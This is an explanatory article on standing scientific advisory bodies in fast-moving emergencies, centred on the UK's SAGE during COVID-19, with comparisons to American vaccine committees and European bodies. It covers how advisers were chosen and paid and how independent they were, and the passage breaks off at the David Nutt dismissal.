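# Standing scientific advisory bodies in fast-moving emergencies

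## The advisory bodies and their place in government

A scientific advisory body is a group of experts whom a government asks for an account of the evidence, while ministers or officials decide what to do. Some of these bodies meet regularly. Others meet only when something has gone wrong, using a secretariat, lists of experts and an agreed reporting line that officials maintain in the meantime. Both count as standing bodies in an emergency because the body, or the means to assemble it, exists before the emergency begins.

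The COVID-19 pandemic was the hardest test that standing scientific advisory bodies have faced, and it left a large public record, especially in the United Kingdom and the United States. The main British body was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Its nearest American counterparts were two vaccine committees with much narrower remits. The record now also interests people outside public health, because governments and international organisations have begun to set up expert bodies on advanced AI that may also have to advise quickly.

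### Why governments ask outsiders

Governments make their first decisions in a new pandemic with very little evidence. In *Chapter 3* of their 2023 technical report on the COVID-19 pandemic, the UK's chief medical officers and their colleagues listed what they urgently needed to know in the opening months: how mortality varied with age, how fast cases were doubling, and by what routes the virus spread. No drug or vaccine existed for it. With so little data, governments need specialists to judge which early figures to believe and how much to infer from them.

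More than 10,000 British civil servants belong to the government's science and engineering profession, and departments run over 70 expert committees. But an emergency calls for particular specialities at short notice, and many of the people who have them work in universities. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser during the pandemic, told the public inquiry that outsourcing research to universities had left Public Health England, the national public health agency, with limited scientific capacity of its own. The inquiry's report on decision-making at the centre of government, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), cites this among the reasons the agency struggled.

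Having too many advisers is also a problem. A minister who calls five professors may get five different answers and have no good way to choose among them. An advisory body is more useful than these separate calls if it has heard all five professors and can tell the minister where they agree and how sure they are.

### From BSE to SAGE

Britain learned some of this from bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). During the outbreak in the 1990s, ministers repeatedly assured the public that beef was safe, relying on a scientific report whose authors had stressed how uncertain they were. In March 1996 the government acknowledged a link to a fatal brain disease in humans, which has since killed some 178 people in the UK. *Science advice in a crisis* (Sasse, Haddon and Nice, 2020), a study for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, also points out that the advisory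 group the government set up in 1990 lacked any medical epidemiologist or expert in human public health.

When foot-and-mouth disease broke out in 2001, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser assembled a science group to advise on the outbreak. Until 2009, according to the Institute for Government, ministers got expert advice either from specialist groups like this one or through the government's chief scientific and medical advisers. The government then made this improvised arrangement a permanent procedure, called SAGE, shortly before it was first used in the swine flu pandemic.

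In her 2010 review of the response to swine flu, Deirdre Hine recommended that governments across the UK receive one unified statement of the science. SAGE's practice of issuing a consensus statement, a single agreed account in place of individual experts' opinions, comes from that recommendation.

Over the next decade SAGE met for floods, a volcano, an earthquake and a damaged dam. Wainwright (2023), a witness statement to the inquiry by the director of the Government Office for Science, gives the dates and the number of meetings for each activation before COVID-19:

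| Emergency | Period of activation | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu pandemic | May 2009 – January 2010 | 22 |
| Volcanic ash from Iceland | April – June 2010 | 4 |
| Fukushima nuclear accident | March – April 2011 | 10 |
| Winter flooding | February 2014 | 3 |
| Ebola in West Africa | October – December 2014 | 3 |
| Nepal earthquake | 27 April 2015 | 1 |
| Zika outbreak (precautionary) | February – August 2016 | 5 |
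| Salisbury and Amesbury poisonings | 2018 | not public |
| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (precautionary) | May 2018 – May 2019 | 3 |
| Toddbrook reservoir | 6 August 2019 | 1 |

Some accounts give nine earlier activations, not ten. SAGE's web page, *About us*, leaves out the Salisbury nerve agent poisonings. The government has released no details of SAGE's meetings about them.

The entries marked "precautionary" are meetings that the Government Chief Scientific Adviser called on his own initiative, before ministers had activated the government's crisis arrangements. This is why sources differ on when SAGE first met about COVID-19. The Government Office for Science's *Opening Statement on Behalf of the Government Office of Science* to the inquiry counts the precautionary meeting of 22 January 2020 as "SAGE 1" and the meeting of 28 January as "SAGE 2", and the inquiry also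 counts from 22 January. The Government Office for Science's *SAGE Checkpoint Review*, an internal review from the middle of the pandemic, gives 28 January as the first meeting, probably because it left out the precautionary one, which was numbered only afterwards.

From then until February 2022, SAGE met 105 times, about twice as often as in all earlier activations with published figures combined. More than 350 scientists took part or contributed work. It was not designed for such long and heavy use. SAGE usually helps for the first few weeks, after which the responsible department and its agencies take over. Sasse and colleagues describe how, in 2020, the prime minister's office kept control at the centre and kept SAGE going even after the crisis meeting it was supposed to serve had stopped.

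### One question's route through the system

COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, is the crisis meeting where ministers agree the central government's response to a major emergency. The prime minister or another senior minister chairs it. SAGE takes its questions from COBR and reports to it.

Two officials bring scientific advice to ministers. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, a post that dates from 1964, advises the prime minister and cabinet and normally chairs SAGE. Vallance, a clinical academic with a background in pharmacology, held the post from 2018 to 2023. The Chief Medical Officer, a post created in 1855, is the government's principal medical adviser and co-chairs SAGE in health emergencies. Chris Whitty, an epidemiologist and infectious disease physician, had held that post for about three months when the pandemic began. He and Vallance spoke several times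 a day.

In early 2020, ministers faced the question of what closing the schools would do to the epidemic.

Scientific advice should begin with a commission, a formal request for advice on a stated question. COBR's secretariat works with the departments concerned to turn a general worry into a question that scientists can answer from evidence. One veteran of earlier crises gave Sasse and colleagues "how toxic is Novichok?", from the Salisbury poisonings, as an example of a good question. The question of closing schools was much harder. A modeller cannot estimate the effect of closure without knowing which pupils would stay at home and for how long, and the scientists had little idea which options ministers were prepared to consider.

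The commission then goes to SAGE's secretariat in the Government Office for Science, the small office that supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. A team of about five civil servants there looks after everything to do with emergencies in ordinary times. The secretariat finds out which groups of specialists can help. Three mattered most in early 2020:

- SPI-M-O, the epidemic modellers, would estimate how far closures might slow transmission. It is the operational arm of a modelling committee that the health department keeps in being between emergencies, and it supplied SAGE with forecasts, scenarios and consensus statements.
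- SPI-B, the behavioural scientists, would consider what families might do with the children at home. The group descends from one formed for swine flu, whose remit had included communications. When SAGE revived it in February 2020 officials dropped that part, on the ground that communicating with the public was the government's job.
- NERVTAG, a permanent health department committee on new respiratory viruses, would assess the virus itself, including the threat it posed and the options for managing it. Its regular client is the Chief Medical Officer.

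Sources disagree on whether NERVTAG was part of SAGE. In its opening statement, the Government Office for Science described NERVTAG as a sub-group of SAGE from 28 January. According to the office's internal review, it was never formally a sub-group, and Hallett agrees that it stayed separate. Under the health department's protocol, NERVTAG should have stood down once the emergency started, but officials kept it running for its expertise. It took commissions from SAGE, the health department and Public Health England.

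The groups' papers go to a meeting of SAGE, which reviews them and tries to agree on one account of the evidence. SAGE has no permanent members, so the secretariat and chairs decide whom to invite based on the questions to be discussed. Participants, who are government advisers or outside scientists, debate the science. Observers from government departments listen, may ask for clarification, and report back to their colleagues. On 18 March SAGE advised that the evidence now supported closing schools across the country, and the government announced the closures the same day.

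SAGE gives its advice in written minutes and oral briefings. The secretariat writes the minutes in language that a non-scientist can follow, and the co-chairs approve them. Wainwright stated that they usually reach the Cabinet Office and other departments within 48 hours. The minutes are the official record and are written as a consensus statement. Under the current *SAGE Guidance* (2024), the Government Chief Scientific Adviser usually represents SAGE at COBR's ministerial meetings and has to be able to explain the full range of its views, including those from outside his or her own field. Vallance and Whitty also briefed the prime minister regularly, and told the inquiry that they tried to convey the spread of opinion around SAGE's central view. On a day like 18 March, the government must have relied mostly on oral advice, since minutes that take up to two days cannot inform a decision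 made within hours. However, oral advice reaches only the people in the room and anyone who sees a note of what was said.

SAGE does not weigh the lost schooling against the infections avoided, and it gives no economic advice, which is the Treasury's responsibility. Officials serving COBR are supposed to combine the scientific, economic, legal and practical advice so that ministers can decide.

This sequence lasted only a few weeks. In mid-March the government set up several new ministerial groups to run the response, and Vallance found it hard to tell how scientific advice was reaching them. Departments also sent requests straight to the sub-groups instead of through the secretariat, so requests overlapped. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the sub-group on how the virus spreads through buildings and other environments, recalled commissions from the Cabinet Office with "almost impossible timescales".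 SPI-M-O was swamped with requests to model policy options in finer detail than the data could support. In retrospect, Whitty thought that a central clearing house, with senior scientists and officials sorting the requests, should have existed from early on. In the summer of 2020, the Government Office for Science and a new Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office agreed a similar process for sorting and tracking commissions.

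SPI-M-O's scientists also often ran analyses that nobody had commissioned and brought them to the group. Some SAGE scientists told Sasse and colleagues that they began to set their own questions because the government was not asking about things that clearly mattered. For example, it was clear in March that the return of students to universities would be a problem in the autumn, but the government asked SAGE about it almost too late to affect policy.

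Hallett concluded that SAGE gave high-quality advice under sustained pressure and needed no fundamental change, although it had weaknesses in recruitment, commissioning and support for participants. Sasse and colleagues, writing in the middle of the crisis, were more worried about how ministers used the advice than about how SAGE produced it. The two assessments are compatible, and both draw heavily on the testimony of people who ran SAGE or sat on it. That calls for some caution, but several of those witnesses were openly critical of SAGE.

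SAGE advises the whole UK, but the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own health policy. Each relied on SAGE at first, then formed its own group to apply the advice locally. Scotland formed its group because the first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, complained that SAGE's advice took too little account of Scottish circumstances and that her ministers could not question its scientists directly. Northern Ireland did not form its group until 27 April 2020, partly because the official who founded it had been away ill.

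### The United States: several bodies, no centre

The United States had no equivalent of SAGE. The federal government had permanent committees for some narrow questions, a political task force at the top, and an arrangement with the national science academies for much of the work between the two.

The permanent committees work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which Congress passed to control the many groups of outsiders advising federal agencies, often out of public view. An agency that wants collective advice from a committee with outside members must generally give the committee a written charter stating its purpose and the official it reports to. The members must represent a fair balance of views. The agency must announce meetings in advance, hold them in public unless a specific exemption applies, and make the committee's papers available. The committee can only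 advise, unless another law gives it a further role. SAGE has no equivalent statute and runs on official guidance intended to be flexible and not prescriptive.

Two FACA committees dealt with COVID-19 vaccines, at different stages. The Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC) advises the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the regulator that decides whether a vaccine may be used. The FDA asks the committee about the evidence on safety and effectiveness, and the members discuss the questions and usually vote. The agency does not have to follow the vote. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which dates from 1964, advises the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. It recommends who should receive a vaccine, at what age, in how many doses and, when supplies are short, in what order. The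 director may accept or reject these recommendations, but they have consequences that SAGE's advice lacks, because federal law ties much of the insurance coverage for vaccines to them.

The authorisation and rollout of the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States show the division of labour. On 10 December 2020 a majority of VRBPAC voted that the benefits of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and over. The FDA authorised it the next day. On 12 December ACIP recommended it for the same age group. ACIP had already advised that health workers and residents of long-term care homes should be vaccinated first.

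At the federal level, school closures, border controls and hospital capacity were matters for the White House Coronavirus Task Force, not for either committee. The administration announced the Task Force on 29 January 2020. The health secretary, Alex Azar, chaired it until Vice President Mike Pence took over in late February. Its members included government scientists such as Anthony Fauci, head of the national institute for infectious diseases, and officials responsible for transport, homeland security and the budget. It was meant to coordinate the federal response as well as advise the president, so it was more like a version of COBR that included scientists than like SAGE. FACA does not apply to groups made up entirely of federal officials, so the Task Force needed no charter and had no duty to meet in public. The federal government also lacked the authority to make many of the decisions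 the Task Force discussed, including school closures, which state governors and local school districts ordered.

The White House science office and the health department turned to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for independent advice on questions outside the vaccine committees' remits. The National Academies are a private body that has advised the federal government under a congressional charter since 1863, and their full studies often take a year or more. In March 2020 they set up a committee on emerging infectious diseases that answered single questions in short letters called rapid expert consultations. One of them, dated 1 April, addressed whether the virus might spread through the air when people merely talk or breathe. In form, these consultations were the closest American equivalent to a SAGE commission, because outside scientists quickly answered a stated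 question for an official who was waiting for the answer. However, there was no fixed route from the letter to the meeting where someone would make the decision.

### What to compare

Seven properties affect how well these bodies serve in an emergency. Standing is how much of the body exists beforehand. In January 2020 ACIP had appointed members and a calendar of meetings, while SAGE had a secretariat and lists of names. Membership is who sits on the body and how they were chosen, and independence depends on who can appoint or dismiss them. Speed is the time from the first warning to advice that a decision-maker can use. Consensus covers whether the body gives one agreed account or several competing ones, and what happens to those who disagree. Transparency is what the body publishes and how soon. FACA committees normally meet in public, while SAGE, before 2020, released its advice only after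 a crisis had ended. The seventh property is whether the body only advises or also decides. In the British design SAGE advises and COBR decides, while the White House Task Force did both.

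## Standing members, expert registers and how advisers are chosen

"Standing" can mean four things. A body may have permanent members, appointed for a term, who meet whether or not there is an emergency. It may have a permanent secretariat and a procedure that tells officials whom to call and where the advice should go, with experts joining only when called. There may be a register of experts who are willing to help if asked. Or a government may employ its own scientists in a public agency, where they run the laboratories and collect the data that outside advisers depend on.

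A government can have any of these without the others, and they go wrong in different ways. Permanent members know each other and can meet within days, but whoever appointed them had to guess what the next emergency would be. A secretariat can invite anyone but tends to invite people it has heard of. A register is cheap but goes out of date, and the experts on it may not be free in an emergency. Agency staff have to be paid even in years without an emergency, which makes them easy to cut.

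### What existed in January 2020

SAGE had no permanent members, so its participants could change from one meeting to the next, which Hallett considered an advantage. A committee appointed by ministers in 2018 to advise on respiratory viruses might well have lacked an engineer who understood ventilation. SAGE could invite one, Catherine Noakes of the University of Leeds, when airborne spread indoors became a pressing question.

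NERVTAG, by contrast, had standing members and a chair, Peter Horby of the University of Oxford, who had held the post since May 2018. It met about the new virus on 13 January 2020, nine days before SAGE. ACIP had up to 15 voting members. The CDC publicly invites nominations, and the US health secretary then appoints members for overlapping terms of up to four years. By April 2020 ACIP had a working group on COVID-19 vaccines, eight months before there was a vaccine to recommend.

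Standing committees are ready when an emergency begins, but their expertise is narrow. NERVTAG's members are specialists in respiratory viruses and ACIP's mostly in vaccines and immunisation, so neither committee could have taken on all the questions put to SAGE. A minister may also be able to dismiss appointed members. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of ACIP in June 2025.

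Some bodies mix the two designs. VRBPAC has 15 permanent voting seats, but the FDA can add temporary voting members with particular expertise. In December 2020, 22 people voted on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Under the current *SAGE Guidance*, an existing committee can become SAGE if it covers all the issues, form a sub-group if it covers some of them, or stay separate and keep in touch with SAGE, as NERVTAG did.

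Another benefit of permanent members may be that they have already worked together. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that its links with the behavioural scientists of SPI-B were "non-existent initially". SPI-M-O and NERVTAG, which both grew out of committees that met in ordinary times, worked together well. Two pairs of groups are limited evidence, but Hallett was concerned to learn that modellers, clinicians and behavioural scientists were again working apart during the mpox outbreak of 2022. She called the problem systemic and suggested that some people sit on more than one sub-group.

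The inquiry's evidence on agency staff is mostly about shortages. Hallett compared Public Health England's 2019/20 budget of £287 million with the £37 billion that the government allocated to NHS Test and Trace, the pandemic testing and contact-tracing service. The figures are not directly comparable, because the larger sum paid for testing on a scale that no agency would maintain in ordinary times. But none of the four nations had any standing capacity for a large test and trace system. Vallance compared public health science to an army, which has to be ready even when there is no war.

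Northern Ireland's Public Health Agency was weaker still. Officials had worried since 2017 about its loss of staff and experience. In February 2020 a senior medical officer wrote that the agency and the board that commissioned health services had less capacity and resilience than during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The agency had neither the people nor the expertise to write its own guidance, so it adapted Public Health England's.

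### Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland build their own

The governments of Wales and Northern Ireland began 2020 with chief medical and scientific advisers but no group to apply SAGE's advice to local circumstances. Wales created its Technical Advisory Cell on 27 February 2020, five weeks after SAGE's first meeting. The cell was a secretariat, while the experts sat in a Technical Advisory Group, which was working as a separate body by the end of March. The group had nine sub-groups by October and had met 149 times by May 2022.

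Rob Orford, the Welsh government's chief scientific adviser for health, chaired both. He thought Wales might have reacted differently from January onwards if such a cell had been in place earlier. He may be right, and the Welsh government has since made the cell a permanent division. But Wales may have needed a more direct route from scientists to ministers as much as it needed a secretariat. It already had an agency with its own scientists, Public Health Wales, and Hallett found that ministers did not consult it adequately in January and February. The agency's advice normally reached ministers through the Chief Medical Officer for Wales, and Mark Drakeford, the first minister, could not rule out that hearing from it more directly would have changed what his government did.

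Wales also missed SAGE's first meetings. The secretariat invited Peter Halligan, the Chief Scientific Adviser for Wales, who did not attend because health was outside his remit. Orford had raised the question of who should represent Wales with Halligan in August 2019, but nobody had settled it. Orford first attended on 11 February, as an observer, and became a participant on 5 March. Northern Ireland received no invitation to the first meeting, while an official from Scotland's health protection agency attended from the start.

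Nobody was condensing SAGE's papers for ministers in Northern Ireland until its Strategic Intelligence Group began on 27 April 2020. The group's founder, Ian Young, was the chief scientific adviser at the health department and had been on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March. Michael McBride, Northern Ireland's Chief Medical Officer, told the inquiry that small jurisdictions have too many "single critical points of failure". Hallett added that they have very few people able to challenge the advice. In 2024 Northern Ireland created a chief scientific and technology adviser for its whole government, supported by a network of advisers.

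Scotland's advisory group had distinguished members and good access to SAGE's papers but poor access to decision-makers. Its main route to ministers was the Chief Medical Officer for Scotland. Gregor Smith, who held that post for most of 2020, attended 8 of the group's 40 meetings that year, and deputies often went in his place. Andrew Morris, the chair, said that ideally the group would have been part of "mature and pre-existing advisory structures".

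### The Netherlands, France and Germany

Like SAGE, the Dutch Outbreak Management Team has a procedure ready before an outbreak. The national public health institute convenes the team, the institute's head of infectious disease control chairs it, and specialists join according to the disease. The team first met about the new coronavirus on 24 January 2020.

France set up its Conseil scientifique on 11 March 2020, at President Emmanuel Macron's request. Its initial group of about a dozen members, led by the immunologist Jean-François Delfraissy, included an anthropologist and a sociologist. A law of 23 March gave it a statutory basis, and it was dissolved at the end of July 2022. France already had a permanent public health council with appointed members, but Macron wanted a new group for this emergency.

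Germany's federal government had no comparable council until December 2021, when Olaf Scholz's new administration appointed one with 19 members, which first met on 14 December. Before then the government relied on the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, and on scientists whom the chancellor's office consulted individually.

| Body | What was in place at the start of 2020 | First meeting or creation for COVID-19 |
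|---|---|---|
| NERVTAG (UK) | Appointed members and a chair | 13 January 2020 |
| SAGE (UK) | Secretariat, procedure and lists of experts | 22 January 2020 |
| Outbreak Management Team (Netherlands) | Procedure, chair and agency support | 24 January 2020 |
| Technical Advisory Cell (Wales) | No group | 27 February 2020 |
| Conseil scientifique (France) | No group | 11 March 2020 |
| Strategic Intelligence Group (Northern Ireland) | No group | 27 April 2020 |
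| Expert council (Germany) | No group | 14 December 2021 |

All the bodies that existed in some form beforehand met in January, and none of the others did. This is good evidence that preparation saves weeks in assembling a group, but not that the country then did better. In the first wave Germany, with no council, had far fewer deaths per head than the Netherlands, France or the UK. Seven bodies are far too few to tell whether an advisory group helped or harmed, because the countries also differed in how many people had brought the virus home by early March, how much testing their laboratories could do and how many intensive care beds they had. It is also unclear from the dates when ministers first heard good advice, since a German minister could telephone the Robert Koch Institute in January 2020.

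### How SAGE found its people

The Government Office for Science found in its internal review that, in January 2020, SAGE's operating procedure already contained lists of experts. Officials used them to find the first participants, but the questions soon went beyond the specialities on the lists. Vallance and Whitty decided with the secretariat whom to invite first, and included people who had modelled epidemics in earlier emergencies such as Ebola.

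This was a reasonable way to assemble a group in a few days. But Hallett found no "systematic process" for ensuring that the experts were varied enough, and Vallance accepted that there was a tendency to appoint people who were already "known", which put diversity at risk. The sub-groups were even less formal. Until May 2020, according to the Government Office for Science, there was no formal process for creating them or adding members, who came from government departments or from the networks of scientists already taking part.

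Availability also limited who could advise. Lucy Yardley, a health psychologist who co-chaired SPI-B from April 2020, told the inquiry that nobody had time in the early stages to search systematically for a representative group. Only people who could take substantial time away from work and home could contribute much. This must have favoured senior academics over doctors on hospital wards, parents of young children and researchers on short contracts. SAGE participants noticed that most of them were well established, and some suggested inviting people earlier in their careers.

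The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland recruited in much the same way. Members of Scotland's group came through existing networks. In Northern Ireland, Young approached people after talking to McBride, then asked them to suggest others. Some members of the Welsh group and its sub-groups felt that it lacked diversity and that its discussions therefore included too little challenge.

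The most specific complaint came from Leon Danon, a University of Bristol modeller who joined SPI-M-O in February 2020. He told the inquiry that modellers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group. He thought its advice would have been more robust if a broader group had done the analysis from the outset.

Membership records partly support the first half of this complaint. The government's *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups* (2022) names 103 participants for SPI-M-O, of whom 33 belonged to one or both of those institutions, a large share but not a majority. However, the list covers the whole pandemic, and the group broadened over time. The change log of the government's web page *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2022) records new members of the modelling group in December 2020 and another 14 participants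 in June 2021. The share may therefore have been higher in early 2020, when the most important advice was given. A head count also doesn't show who spoke or whose models the group used.

It is harder to judge whether this made the advice worse. The two institutions had large teams with experience of earlier epidemics, and SAGE needed results within days, so leaving them out would have been unreasonable. A better criticism is that SAGE could have brought in other teams earlier to check their work.

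Participants told a Government Office for Science review that SAGE had a good range of institutions and about the right balance of disciplines, although epidemiologists had a stronger voice at first and the same few people did most of the talking. The review heard mainly from government scientists, SAGE participants and the chairs of SAGE's sub-groups, so people who had not been invited to SAGE had no chance to disagree.

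Scotland's group had no expert in health economics or ethics and no direct representation of the people most at risk from the virus. Hallett thought that such experts would probably have added useful evidence. In the SAGE review, some participants asked for economists and sociologists, though economic advice was outside SAGE's remit. SAGE included more disciplines over time, and its final list of participants includes Laura Bear, an anthropologist, and Michael Parker, a bioethicist.

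Whitty warned the inquiry that if SAGE had included "every possible representative group", the people present would have had less opportunity to debate and challenge the science, and the group could have become "impossibly large". Hallett accepted this danger but still wanted a better balance of disciplines, backgrounds and experience, partly to guard against groupthink.

Whitty's point is a good argument for keeping SAGE small, but it does not justify any particular choice of participants. The secretariat could have replaced a third or fourth modeller with a care home doctor without enlarging the group. It could also have rotated participants. Several participants told the Government Office for Science that quieter periods would have been a good time to bring in new people and let the first group rest.

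The current *SAGE Guidance* addresses some of these criticisms. It says SAGE should include "the most appropriate, rather than the most accessible experts", and should avoid relying too heavily on particular people or overburdening them in a long emergency. Officials planning for emergencies that may involve secret intelligence should also make sure some participants already have high-level security clearance, because outside experts without it may be unable to see the evidence.

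### What advisers declared

SAGE participants must declare personal and business interests relevant to the meetings they attend. The government added a link to the published declarations on 8 January 2021, nearly a year after SAGE's first meeting on COVID-19. In the last version, the *SAGE COVID-19 register of participants' interests* (2022), many participants declared nothing, while others listed dozens of posts and grants.

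Several advisers declared ties to companies with a stake in the pandemic. Vallance held shares in the drug company GSK, his former employer, until March 2021 because of a mandatory holding period. The partner of John Edmunds, an epidemic modeller, had worked for GSK until May 2020. Several manufacturers had given Horby free drugs for clinical trials. Microsoft and Amazon had given free computing time to Neil Ferguson's modelling centre at Imperial. David Halpern owned 7.5 per cent of the Behavioural Insights Team, the company he ran, which advised the Cabinet Office on behaviour.

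None of this shows that anyone gave biased advice. Experts on vaccines and drug trials have usually worked with the companies that make the products, and excluding them all would leave a government with less knowledgeable advisers. But how informative a declaration is depends on what participants are asked to declare. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took part in SAGE in a personal capacity as a data scientist and declared no interests. That is consistent with a rule covering only interests relevant to the meetings attended, but readers have to find out for themselves what else a participant does.

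ACIP has stricter rules, partly because its members vote. Employees of vaccine manufacturers cannot be voting members, and members with a conflict of interest on a particular vaccine must abstain from the vote. SAGE does not vote, so its chairs have to judge how much weight to give the views of someone with an interest.

### Unpaid work, exhaustion and threats

Most of the outside scientists on SAGE and its sub-groups were not paid for this work. That arrangement suits a short emergency, in which a university can spare a professor for a few weeks, but in this one the work went on for two years. Jonathan Van-Tam, who was salaried as a Deputy Chief Medical Officer, recalled working about 16 hours a day, seven days a week, at the beginning. Edmunds called the workload "enormous and unrelenting". Noakes said it sometimes felt as though people in government had forgotten that outside participants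 had day jobs.

The government did give the universities most affected a flat-rate lump sum to cover teaching and other duties until at least the end of March 2021, according to an early version of the web page *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2021). Noakes told the inquiry that such funding was "nowhere close to the financial value of the time that experts put in". A research grant helped pay for the modelling team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, but the scheme lasted at most 18 months and allowed no extensions. Michael Gravenor's team at Swansea University modelled the epidemic for the Welsh government without payment until August 2021, and he said this would not be feasible again.

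The shortage also affected the advice. SPI-B had no staff to search and summarise the polling data, policy documents and rapid studies that were its main sources. Noakes's group on the spread of the virus in buildings could do few thorough reviews of the published research. Medley said SPI-M-O's participants made up for the lack of resources by working longer days, possibly with some loss of performance.

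Paying advisers may make them less independent, because a scientist on a government contract may hesitate to criticise the government, or may appear to. The Government Office for Science observed in its review that unpaid participants have a large degree of independence, and some participants worried about how pay would look. A fixed daily rate, set in advance and the same for everyone, reduces the risk to independence because it gives an adviser little reason to please a minister. Unpaid work, however, favours people whose employers can spare them. Hallett concluded that relying on the goodwill of experts and their employers was neither sustainable nor fair.

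The abuse was worse than the workload for some of them. In June 2021 two men assaulted Whitty in a London park, and he needed close police protection for nine months. People threatened to cut the throats of Van-Tam's family, and police asked the family in the middle of the night if they would move out for a few days. Photographers waited outside scientists' houses, and some published details made a home address identifiable. Julia Gog, a University of Cambridge mathematician who advised SAGE, said she was completely unprepared for the flood of media requests and received abuse from people who regarded scientists as "fair game". Vallance said there were too few resources to offer every participant media training early on.

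Devi Sridhar, a professor of global public health who sat unpaid on Scotland's advisory group, received death threats and became the subject of online conspiracy theories. She told the inquiry that she did not know whether she would serve on such a group again. Van-Tam feared that people would not sign up for these roles in another pandemic. There are no figures on how many scientists would now refuse, but a register of willing experts is much less useful if the treatment of earlier advisers has deterred the people on it from serving.

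### The recommendations and the government's reply

Hallett made three recommendations on these matters, all addressed at least in part to the Government Office for Science:

- Recommendation 2 is to invite the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to nominate a few representatives to attend SAGE from the outset of an emergency. SAGE would decide whether each was a participant or an observer.
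- Recommendation 3 is to maintain a register of experts across the UK who are willing to advise in a broad range of emergencies, and to refresh it regularly through open calls for applications.
- Recommendation 5 is to write standard terms of appointment for all participants. These should cover the role and the likely time commitment, payment for time away from the person's main job, access to support services, and advice on personal and online security. It also applies to the governments of Scotland and Wales and to Northern Ireland's health department.

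The UK government replied in March 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026). It broadly agreed with the inquiry's recommendations, but it committed much more firmly to some of these three than to others.

It treated Recommendation 2 as done. The chief scientific advisers of the three devolved governments will receive invitations from the outset, as observers unless the emergency or their expertise justifies a larger role. The governments' chief medical officers will also receive invitations in health emergencies. This would have helped in 2020 but would not have completely solved Wales's problem, because Orford was neither the Chief Scientific Adviser for Wales nor the Chief Medical Officer. Under the new rules he could attend as a deputy or an additional official, but somebody would still have to ask for him.

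In response to Recommendation 3, the Cabinet Office said that the Government Office for Science already maintains a register of experts for SAGE. The office will refresh the register and, during 2026, revise how it selects experts so that it draws on more disciplines, institutions and backgrounds. Open calls are only a "longer-term ambition". The government will explore options ranging from a single call covering every risk and discipline to smaller calls aimed at particular gaps. It is concerned about the number of applicants, the work of assessing them and the cost. It also wants to keep the register small enough to use in a crisis and to be able to find other experts quickly in an unforeseen emergency.

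These reservations are partly justified. SAGE has advised on volcanic ash, a nerve agent and a cracked dam, and an open call covering all such risks could bring in thousands of applications from people it will never need. SAGE also had lists in January 2020 and soon outgrew them, which supports the view that a list is not enough. But that experience is a reason to change how people get onto the register. If officials and existing advisers suggest all the names, refreshing the list will mostly add more people they already know.

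Targeted calls look practical. ACIP fills its seats after public invitations for nominations, though it has far fewer specialities to cover. In May 2026 the Department for Business and Trade (2026) published an open registration of interest for its College of Experts. It asked applicants for a statement of up to 750 words and sorted applicants by expertise. Neither is an emergency body, but an open call for SAGE would also take place between emergencies, when there is no rush. Hallett also suggested annual meetings so that experts from different fields would know each other before they had to work together.

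In its reply to Recommendation 5, the Cabinet Office says participants already receive guidance on their role, dealing with the media, wellbeing services, and personal and online security. The Government Office for Science will review these terms by 2027. It will also write guidance on when compensation "may be applicable" for universities, other institutions and companies whose staff contribute extensively to a long activation. Hallett had recommended payment whenever the work takes people away from their main job. The government's more cautious version would compensate employers, and only in some cases. That would suit a professor whose university needs to hire a replacement lecturer, but it offers nothing obvious to a self-employed specialist. Until the new guidance exists, the *SAGE Guidance* provides only for prompt payment of personal expenses, and other costs need a business case.

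The UK government records progress on an online dashboard. Under its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry implementation dashboard user guide*, a recommendation is closed only when the required work is complete. The Welsh Government (2026) first published its own dashboard on 7 April. In early December 2026, the UK government had a few weeks left to finish revising its selection process and longer to settle the terms for advisers. It has set no date for open calls.

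## Independence: who can appoint and dismiss the advisers

An adviser's terms of appointment determine who picks the adviser and who can dismiss them. A scientist whom a minister can dismiss by letter may write with the minister's reaction in mind. The usual remedy is to make advisers "independent", but that word covers five separate protections, and a body can have some without the others.

Limits on a minister's power to appoint and dismiss advisers stop the minister from simply picking people who agree, and let experts keep their seats after giving unwelcome advice. With some control of the agenda, experts can raise questions nobody has asked or meet against the government's wishes. Staff also affect the body's independence, because they draft the papers and supply the data, and so decide much of what the experts see. If members can speak publicly, a minister cannot easily misreport their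 advice.

| | ACIP | SAGE | UK drugs advisory council in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Health secretary | Chairs and secretariat, by invitation | Home secretary |
| Removal | Health secretary | Chairs and secretariat can stop inviting someone | Home secretary |
| Agenda | A federal official approves meetings and agendas | Mostly government commissions | Ministers' requests and the council's own topics |
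| Staff | CDC employees | Civil servants | Civil servants |
| Public speech | Open meetings, and members may speak for themselves | Participants may speak for themselves | Disputed |

Members of these bodies had little protection against removal. SAGE's participants held no formal seats, so the secretariat could have dropped a troublesome scientist without announcing it. Participants still spoke freely. In June 2020 John Edmunds said on television that locking down earlier would have saved many lives, and he continued to attend SAGE.

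### David Nutt and the right to speak

In October 2009 the British home secretary, Alan Johnson, asked the psychopharmacologist David Nutt to resign as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises ministers on controlled drugs. The request was over a lecture Nutt had given in July, and it came shortly after a text of the lecture was published. In 2008 the council had recommended keeping cannabis in class C, the least serious legal category, but the government moved it up to class B. Nutt criticised that decision in the lecture and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy.

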